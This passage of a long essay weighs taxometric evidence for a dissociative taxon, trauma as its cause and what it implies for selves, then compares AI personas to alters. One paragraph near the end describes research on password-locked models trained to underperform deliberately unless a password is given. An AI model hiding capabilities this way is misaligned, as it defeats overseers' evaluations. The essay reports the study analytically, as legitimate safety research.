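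To study membership itself, researchers would need to find twins who belong to the taxon and check whether their co-twins do too. The DES-T would be a poor way to do this. If membership were entirely inherited, identical twins would always match. But with the error rates from the retest example, only 37% of the identical co-twins of flagged people would also be flagged, the same proportion as when one person is tested twice. Membership would therefore wrongly appear to be mostly not inherited.

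Studies of particular genes haven't found a specific cause either. Pieper and colleagues reported more dissociative symptoms in people with two short copies of a variable stretch of DNA near the serotonin transporter gene. These people had more pathological symptoms than others if they were also more depressed and had experienced trauma. The p-values were 0.02 and 0.04, and such associations from small samples have often failed to replicate. A review, *The Molecular Genetics of Dissociative Symptomatology*, describes preliminary evidence for that gene and four others, including genes involved in the stress response and the brain's capacity to change. We would expect several genes with small effects if dissociation were a continuum, though they could also contribute to a threshold.

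Chiu and colleagues looked for a cognitive cause in 80 psychiatric inpatients in Taiwan. The patients completed some sentences and repeated others after the experimenter, and later had to remember who had supplied the subject of each sentence. Patients who more often misattributed their own words scored higher on amnesia, but also on absorption. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence, general symptoms and trauma history. The specific cause of a taxon should be related to amnesia and not to absorption, so this difficulty recognising one's own thoughts doesn't qualify.

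### Childhood abuse

Waller and colleagues suggested a different kind of specific cause, childhood trauma, which they considered "necessary, but far from sufficient" for pathological dissociation. They suggested that the family environment and perhaps genes might also matter. If they were right, nearly every member of the class should have a history of trauma, but most people with that history need not be members.

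The best sample for testing this comes from New Zealand, where Mulder and colleagues (1998), in *Relationship Between Dissociation, Childhood Sexual Abuse, Childhood Physical Abuse, and Mental Illness*, interviewed 1,028 randomly selected adults using 15 of the DES items. They counted the 6.3% with at least three frequent symptoms as highly dissociative. Childhood sexual abuse was two and a half times as common in this group as in the others, and physical abuse was five times as common. After they adjusted for physical abuse and current mental disorders, sexual abuse had no separate effect, while physical abuse still did. If sexual abuse caused the mental disorders, this adjustment may hide part of its effect.

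Mulder and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only the six DES-T items in their interview. If sexual abuse is a specific cause of the taxon, it should be more strongly linked to these items than to the 15 items, which mix all kinds of dissociation. The link was slightly weaker. People who had been sexually abused had 2.1 times the odds of high dissociation on the six items, compared with 2.6 times on the 15. However, the 95% confidence interval for the six items ran from 0.9 to 4.7, so the two results don't really differ. Mulder and colleagues didn't report the same analysis for physical abuse, which was more strongly linked to dissociation than sexual abuse was.

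Errors in the test would also make a necessary cause look like an ordinary risk factor. Suppose that one person in five suffered abuse, that all taxon members are among them, and that the test again has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would flag 19% of the people who were abused and 5% of the others, so the odds of being flagged would be about 4.5 times as high for those who were abused. That ratio is just inside the New Zealand confidence interval.

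In the Dutch study, Giesbrecht and colleagues compared 55 women who had always remembered being sexually abused as children with 20 who reported no childhood trauma. Scores on the absorption items predicted which group a woman was in, and adding the DES-T or the membership probabilities to those scores did not improve the prediction. At the 0.90 cutoff, 12.7% of the abused women and none of the others were class members, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giesbrecht and colleagues therefore concluded that membership did not differ between the two groups.

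This conclusion is too strong. At the usual cutoff of 0.50, 17 of the 55 abused women were members, compared with 1 of the other 20. A difference that large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. The statistical method also adds predictors one at a time, so when several are closely correlated it tends to keep one and drop the others, even if they predict nearly as well. The study does show that abuse is related to absorption as well as to the supposedly pathological experiences, which is a problem for a theory in which abuse produces those experiences but not absorption.

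The Shanghai figures appear to contradict the idea of a necessary cause. Three factory workers were classified as taxon members, but only one of the 618 workers reported physical or sexual abuse in childhood, so at least two of the three reported none. All three could easily be false positives, since an error rate of 0.5% would produce about three among 618 people. Those who reported no abuse might also have chosen not to disclose it, or have experienced neglect or another trauma that the researchers didn't count.

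The same study reports abuse in 14.5% of outpatients and 7.8% of inpatients, and presents the outpatients' higher rates of dissociation as support for the view that trauma causes it. But patients could qualify for the study by having been abused, which raises the abuse rates in both patient groups compared with the workers. The taxon included 2.0% of outpatients, 1.4% of inpatients and 0.5% of workers, but these differences were not statistically significant.

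Class membership seems to be common after severe and prolonged trauma. In *Attention biases in female survivors of chronic interpersonal violence*, 15 women (65% of the sample) scored above the clinical cutoffs on both the DES and the DES-T. Their first trauma occurred just before age seven, on average. A continuum would also produce many high scorers in such a sample, because trauma could move people further up the scale.

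Abuse is therefore a plausible contributor to pathological dissociation, but the evidence that it is a necessary cause is poor. The studies depend mostly on what adults report about their childhood, and Waller and colleagues acknowledged doubts about such reports from patients with MPD. A study that followed children with documented abuse and a comparison group into adulthood would avoid that problem. If a fair number of people with no documented or reported trauma repeatedly met the criteria for taxon membership and had a dissociative disorder at interview, trauma could not be the taxon's specific cause, though something else could be.

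### Whether people leave the class suddenly

Waller and colleagues followed Strube (1989), who had used taxometric analysis on a different personality type, in predicting that patients leave the class abruptly. They linked the prediction to integration, the merging of alters into a single self. Twin and abuse studies can't test this prediction, and nobody appears to have tested it properly since.

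The patients they cite whose alters merged in stages are not clear counterexamples. Groups of alters merged into larger composites, which then merged in a final step, so a defender can say that the patient stayed in the class until that step and then left it all at once. But any gradual recovery has a last step, so this reply makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. To be useful, the prediction must be that amnesia, depersonalization and the other symptoms improve together over a short period, after a longer time in which they changed little.

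Even in that form, it doesn't follow just from the existence of a taxon. A person with meningitis belongs to a distinct class, yet their fever may fall over several days as they recover. Sudden improvement doesn't prove that there is a class either, because someone whose dissociation is a matter of degree could improve quickly after leaving a violent partner.

Membership probabilities would make a gradual recovery look sudden, because a change on two items can move a patient from one extreme to the other. Scores on the DES itself could make a sudden recovery look gradual. The questions don't specify a recent period, so a patient whose symptoms stopped last week may still answer with the past year in mind.

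Most treatment research can't show whether individual patients change suddenly or gradually, because it reports results for groups. *Impact of dissociation and interpersonal functioning on inpatient treatment*, for example, followed adults through a three-month programme for the effects of early sexual abuse. Patients with more pathological dissociation had more psychiatric symptoms at discharge, but pathological dissociation alone did not predict symptoms a year later. If 50 patients each recover overnight, but on different dates, the group's average score will still decline steadily.

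For a proper test, researchers would need to ask patients every week about that week's symptoms and plot each person's scores separately. They would also need a comparison group of highly dissociative patients outside the taxon. If taxon members typically stayed at one level and then dropped to another, while the comparison patients improved gradually, that pattern would support the existence of a class, since ordinary measurement error would not easily produce it.

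Repeating the stability and diagnosis studies with a better measure would help to show whether their results reflect the taxon itself or the DES-T. Instead of the DES-T, Chiu and colleagues used the Traumatic Dissociation Scale, a 24-item questionnaire that Eve Carlson helped to develop after her work on the DES. Researchers could give such a questionnaire three times to several thousand people who had not been selected for dissociation. Interviewers who didn't know the scores would then assess everyone classed as a member at least once, along with a random sample of the rest. If the members were still mostly different people each time, and interviewers couldn't distinguish them from other high scorers, the eight DES-T items could not explain those results.

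## What a real type would imply for divided identity and for AI personas

Even if researchers ran the larger studies and found the taxon again, so that people with pathological dissociation did form a class with a real boundary, it would not follow that alters are separate selves, or even that they are quite different from the way everyone changes between work and home. A taxon can be several kinds of class, and the members of this one would be people, not alters.

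### What kind of class a taxon could be

Waller and colleagues admit that "taxon" has no precise definition. Following a 1992 article by Meehl, they use it to suggest a "type", a "natural category" or a "nonarbitrary class". A nonarbitrary class only needs a boundary that exists whether or not anyone draws it, but "natural category" suggests that the members also share something deeper, as all gold atoms have 79 protons.

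Philosophers call that deeper something an essence. Kincaid and Sullivan write in *Classifying Psychopathology* that, on the strictest view of natural kinds, all members of a kind share a set of properties that nothing else has, so every individual is either in or out. On the loosest view, a natural kind is just a group of properties that tend to occur together, and individuals can lie anywhere on a continuum. Most contributors to the book prefer a view in between, on which members of a kind share different combinations of features, as relatives do.

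Haslam (2002), in *Kinds of kinds*, proposed that psychiatric categories fall into five kinds. The middle column below follows the summary in *Clusters, lines and webs* (Kovacs, Hill and colleagues, 2022), and the last column applies each kind to dissociation.

| Sort of category | What defines it | What it would mean for pathological dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural kind | A known biological cause | All members have the same underlying abnormality |
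| Discrete kind | A clearly defined syndrome | There is a sharp boundary, whatever produces it |
| Fuzzy kind | No clear boundary | Typical cases cluster together, but some people only partly belong |
| Practical kind | An arbitrary boundary | Clinicians use a cutoff, such as 30 on the DES, because it helps them |
| Non-kind | Dysfunction along several dimensions | People vary in amnesia and in depersonalization, with no class at all |

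A taxometric result in favour of a type would count against the last two but couldn't distinguish among the first three. According to Kincaid and Sullivan, Haslam later pointed out that taxometric procedures indicate a taxon even in artificial data whose "members" have only a family resemblance.

Two members of a dissociative taxon might have no symptoms in common. In the earlier worked example of membership probabilities, someone who scored above the cut on four of the eight items had a 0.53 probability of belonging to the taxon, just enough to count as a member. One person could reach that probability on four of the items and another person on the other four.

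Haslam doubts that any mental disorder meets the strictest standard. Kendler, Zachar and Craver agree in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011). They think essences suit chemical elements and single-gene diseases, but not psychiatric disorders, which have many causes and blurred edges. *What Can Be Learned from Taxometric Analyses* (2001) argues that there is little reason to expect a taxon to have a specific cause, a specific pathology or its own treatment. That may be too pessimistic as a general rule, since bacterial meningitis has all three. But researchers did not discover the cause of meningitis through taxometric analysis, and they would also need separate evidence to find the cause of a dissociative taxon.

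Peter Zachar questions whether an essence settles where a category ends, even in chemistry. In *The Practical Kinds Model as a Pragmatist Theory of Classification* (2002), he imagines Earth joining a galactic community that uses gold as its currency. What we call gold is too common there to serve as money, so attention turns to one particular isotope. People now have a reason to draw the line somewhere else, although the atoms haven't changed. Similarly, a clinic deciding whom to treat and a philosopher counting selves might draw different lines through the same set of symptoms, even if one of those lines coincided with a taxon.

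Dissociative symptoms could also form a taxon even if their causes form a continuum. Suppose vulnerability to dissociation has many small causes and follows a bell curve, and that memory fragments in anyone more than 1.84 standard deviations above average. About 3.3% of people would be above that threshold, the share Waller and Ross estimated for the taxon. Someone at 1.85 would have severe symptoms that someone at 1.83 lacked, though their genes and childhoods might not differ in any important way.

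A taxon can also have social causes. Meehl accepted that learning could produce one, just as a gene or a germ could. This might happen through what the philosopher Ian Hacking called looping effects, in which people change in response to being classified. In the book that Kincaid and Sullivan introduce, Şerife Tekin argues that a diagnosis changes patients partly by changing how they think of themselves. If therapists teach patients to interpret memory lapses as the work of alters, the diagnosis could widen the gap between those patients and everyone else, helping to create a class with a real boundary.

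### From a class of people to a count of selves

When Waller and colleagues explain why healthy people score so low on the DES-T, they write, "They are just not that type of person." Their conclusion is about types of individuals. Each of the 228 patients with MPD contributed one set of answers, regardless of how many alters they had.

We can't tell from finding a taxon whether a patient contains two subjects, meaning two separate points of view from which things are experienced, or is one subject who sometimes can't reach certain memories and feels like somebody else. If every patient in one clinic were of the first kind and every patient in another were of the second, but both groups gave the same questionnaire answers, every covariance and curve would be identical. The taxon would therefore appear in both clinics or in neither.

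People with a tapeworm form a distinct class, and so do people with a broken leg, but only the first group has another creature inside. We know this from examining people's bodies, not from how sharply either group differs from everyone else.

Researchers can study alters directly by teaching something to one identity and testing another. Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues did this with word lists in 2003, using patients whose second identity reported no memory of what the first had learned. The patients still showed knowledge of the first list when tested. This weakens the argument that amnesia between identities shows they are separate subjects, though two subjects could conceivably share one store of memories. Even complete amnesia wouldn't prove them separate, because a person who forgets an evening is still the person who lived through it.

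In *First Person Plural* (1991), the philosopher Stephen Braude argues that alters, unlike ordinary moods, can be distinct centres of self-awareness, each of which treats certain thoughts and experiences as its own. He still thinks a single deeper subject underlies them, partly because alters share so many abilities, such as language, and fit together so well. Both parts of his argument depend on what happens within one patient, so they would be no stronger or weaker if that patient were the only one in the world and there were no class to analyse.

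So a dissociative taxon wouldn't be evidence for several selves, and a philosopher who believes in a single self has no reason to resist it. The American Psychiatric Association's public guide, for example, describes alters as parts of one whole person, which is compatible with a taxon. The taxon could support the more modest claim that these patients are not just unusually moody or imaginative, which might matter to a doctor deciding whether to believe a patient.

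### How close item 22 comes to ordinary life

Item 22 of the DES is the only one of the eight DES-T items directly about having more than one identity. Respondents rate how often they act so differently in two situations that "they feel almost as if they were two different people".

The words "almost" and "as if" make this easy to endorse. A surgeon who is curt in the operating theatre and silly with her children could truthfully circle 30. She doesn't have to forget one situation while she is in the other to endorse the item, and she may find the contrast funny.

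The 1996 data suggest that healthy people did read the item this way, at least sometimes. College students typically answered 5.0, and it was the only DES-T item on which their typical answer was above 0. Patients with anxiety disorders typically answered 7.3 and those with mood disorders 4.9, and both groups typically answered 0 on the other DES-T items. Typical answers were higher for patients with eating disorders, higher still for those with post-traumatic stress disorder, and highest for those with MPD, at 65.6.

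Item 22 also varied the most among people outside the taxon, with a variance of 0.35 compared with 0.05 to 0.15 for the other seven items. Among members, it varied the least of the eight items, with a variance of 0.49. Nonmembers' answers were more spread out on this item than on amnesia or voices, as we would expect if most people have a little of the experience.

Waller and colleagues judged the other seven items to be taxonic before they added item 22, so it doesn't follow that the whole taxon rests on changes of style. A simple check would be to repeat the analysis without item 22. If the class still appeared, its boundary would depend on experiences such as losing track of how one got somewhere, and the surgeon would have no reason to worry about where she falls. If it disappeared, the class would depend more on acting differently in different situations than the theory allows.

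A shared questionnaire item also doesn't show that alters are exaggerated social roles, because the surgeon and a patient with DID can both circle 60 and mean different things. James's boy, who was demure at home and swaggered with his friends, remembered at home what he had said to them. An interviewer would have to ask what the person remembers, whether they could stop, and who they think was acting to tell these cases apart.

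### Whether a continuum would rule out a difference in kind

Even if dissociation turned out to be a continuum, it wouldn't follow that alters are only a stronger form of the surgeon's two manners.

Suppose two groups of memories in a person's mind are joined by up to 100 connections, so that recalling something in one group can bring back something in the other. Some people have 90 connections, some 40, some 3, with no gap in the distribution. A taxometric analysis of the number of connections would find a continuum. But the difference between 1 connection and 0 is a difference in kind, unlike the difference between 41 and 40, because a person with 1 connection can get from any memory to any other, perhaps slowly, and a person with 0 can't.

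Whether minds work like this is an open question. The example shows only that something can vary smoothly while one of its consequences changes abruptly. A taxometric analysis would detect the break if the indicators measured that consequence, here whether the person can get across at all, and if enough people in the sample had lost every connection. The DES measures how often experiences happen, so an analysis based on it could easily miss such a break.

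Continua also allow for differences that have no exact boundary. Orange shades into red, but they are still different colors. Similarly, someone could hold that severe DID involves two selves and ordinary life involves one, and accept that for some people in between there is no fact about how many selves they have. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, because it seems that either someone is having an experience or nobody is. But they object to the idea of half a subject, and more data on dissociation wouldn't answer that objection.

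Nicholas Humphrey and Daniel Dennett start from the continuity between patients and everyone else. In *Speaking for Our Selves* (1989), they compare a self to a head of state who represents a country but isn't a separate thing that runs it. They suggest that every growing mind tries out several candidate selves and normally settles on one. In a person with multiple personality, different candidates fill that role at different times. On this account, a person can have several selves, but having a self amounts to less than we usually suppose.

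A dissociative taxon would not refute them, because settling on a self could have a threshold, as an election does, where a small change in votes puts a different person in office. A continuum wouldn't confirm their theory either, since Braude could accept one and still hold that there is one deeper subject in every case. They and Braude disagree about what a self is, and people's positions on a scale of dissociation don't settle that.

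### AI personas and alters

A large language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can write as many characters, or personas. Developers train it to adopt one, usually a helpful assistant, and users can ask for others. Alters are an obvious comparison because the same model can write as one character and then as another who knows nothing of the first.

A taxon would not by itself show that a change of persona differs in kind from a change of style. The argument for that conclusion also assumes that personas are like alters, which needs its own evidence. Its other premise, that people with alters differ in kind from everyone else, is uncertain, and even if it is true, it concerns which people have alters, not what alters are.

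In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead describe a chatbot as playing a part, and warn against assuming that someone with beliefs and aims is behind it. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a person who says "I'm thinking of an object" normally has one in mind, but a chatbot can say this without having settled on one. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the previous answers. They therefore suggest thinking of the model as maintaining a range of possible characters at once, which narrows as the conversation continues.

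If they are right, a persona is in one way less like a person than an alter is. A patient's alters are supposed to have lasting memories and attitudes, whereas the chatbot in the game hadn't even settled on the object its character was thinking of. The example is less decisive for newer systems, which often write out their reasoning first or keep notes between conversations, and could record the object at the start. Doing so would make the character more consistent, but the system would still be playing a role.

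Amnesia between personas is also easy to misread. If a user tells a model to play a lawyer and then a pirate in a single conversation, the lawyer's words are still in the text the model uses to write the pirate's. If the pirate denies having heard them, this could just be good writing. Two separate conversations may share no information, but that is because the conversations are separate, and it is equally true when the persona is the same in both.

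In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password. This resembles compartmentalization, since the ability was intact but inaccessible. But the lock depended on a password, and a model with such a lock needn't have more than one persona.

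### What a test on personas would need

The DES study compared different people. To learn whether a change of persona differs in kind from a change of style, researchers would have to compare episodes within one system. The closest human equivalent would be a study of moments in one person's life. They could treat each conversation with one model as a unit and test whether the conversations fall into two classes. They could collect 10,000 conversations in a day, but the results would describe only that model. If they compared models instead, they would have fewer cases, and many of the models would be closely related.

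Researchers would also need indicators that don't depend on what the model says about itself. The DES has been in print since 1986, and a model's training text probably contains a good deal about alters, so a persona that reports feeling like two people may be repeating what people have written. Performance on a memory test is harder to explain that way. For example, researchers could mention a locker code while the model is playing a lawyer, then have it play a pirate and choose the code from four options.

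| How often the pirate picks the right code | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 25% | The information isn't reaching the choice |
| Well above 25% | The information is available, whatever the pirate says |
| Well below 25% | The information is available and the model is avoiding the right answer |

The man with conversion blindness who kept picking the right triangle would be in the second row. A control condition without any mention of the code would show whether the model tends to pick certain numbers anyway.

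A taxometric analysis would need several such indicators, perhaps including whether the model's preferences and characteristic mistakes change with the persona. The indicators should be nearly unrelated within each class, which could be difficult to arrange because a single instruction such as "you remember nothing" may affect all of them at once. Combining indicators of different things is also risky. In *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, doing so turned results that favoured a continuum into ambiguous ones, for both teachers and school students.

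The choice of conversations matters most. If researchers write 500 prompts for forgetful pirates and 500 for the ordinary assistant, they will probably find two classes because they built the sample from two groups. Pooling patients with healthy controls can have the same effect. A better sample would come from ordinary use, where people ask for a warmer tone, a sales pitch or a villain's speech as needed. Even then, a companion app and a coding tool may run on the same model with very different standing instructions, and classes found across both might reflect only the difference between the products. Sampling within one product would be safer.

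Nobody appears to have published a taxometric test of this kind. The closest research maps personas inside models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. This result can't settle whether personas form a continuum or classes, because the method, like factor analysis, looks for dimensions and would have found them either way. The characters were also prompted to differ. Lu and colleagues also followed the models through longer simulated conversations, where they tended to drift away from the assistant in therapy-like conversations and stay close to it when helping with code. Conversations like these are closer to what a taxometric test would need, because they don't begin with an instruction to play a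 character.

Developers spend a great deal of effort on training one character, so there could well be a real gap between the assistant and everything else a model can write, like the one between a language someone speaks every day and those they know from a phrasebook. That training would be enough to explain even a clear boundary, without a second subject.
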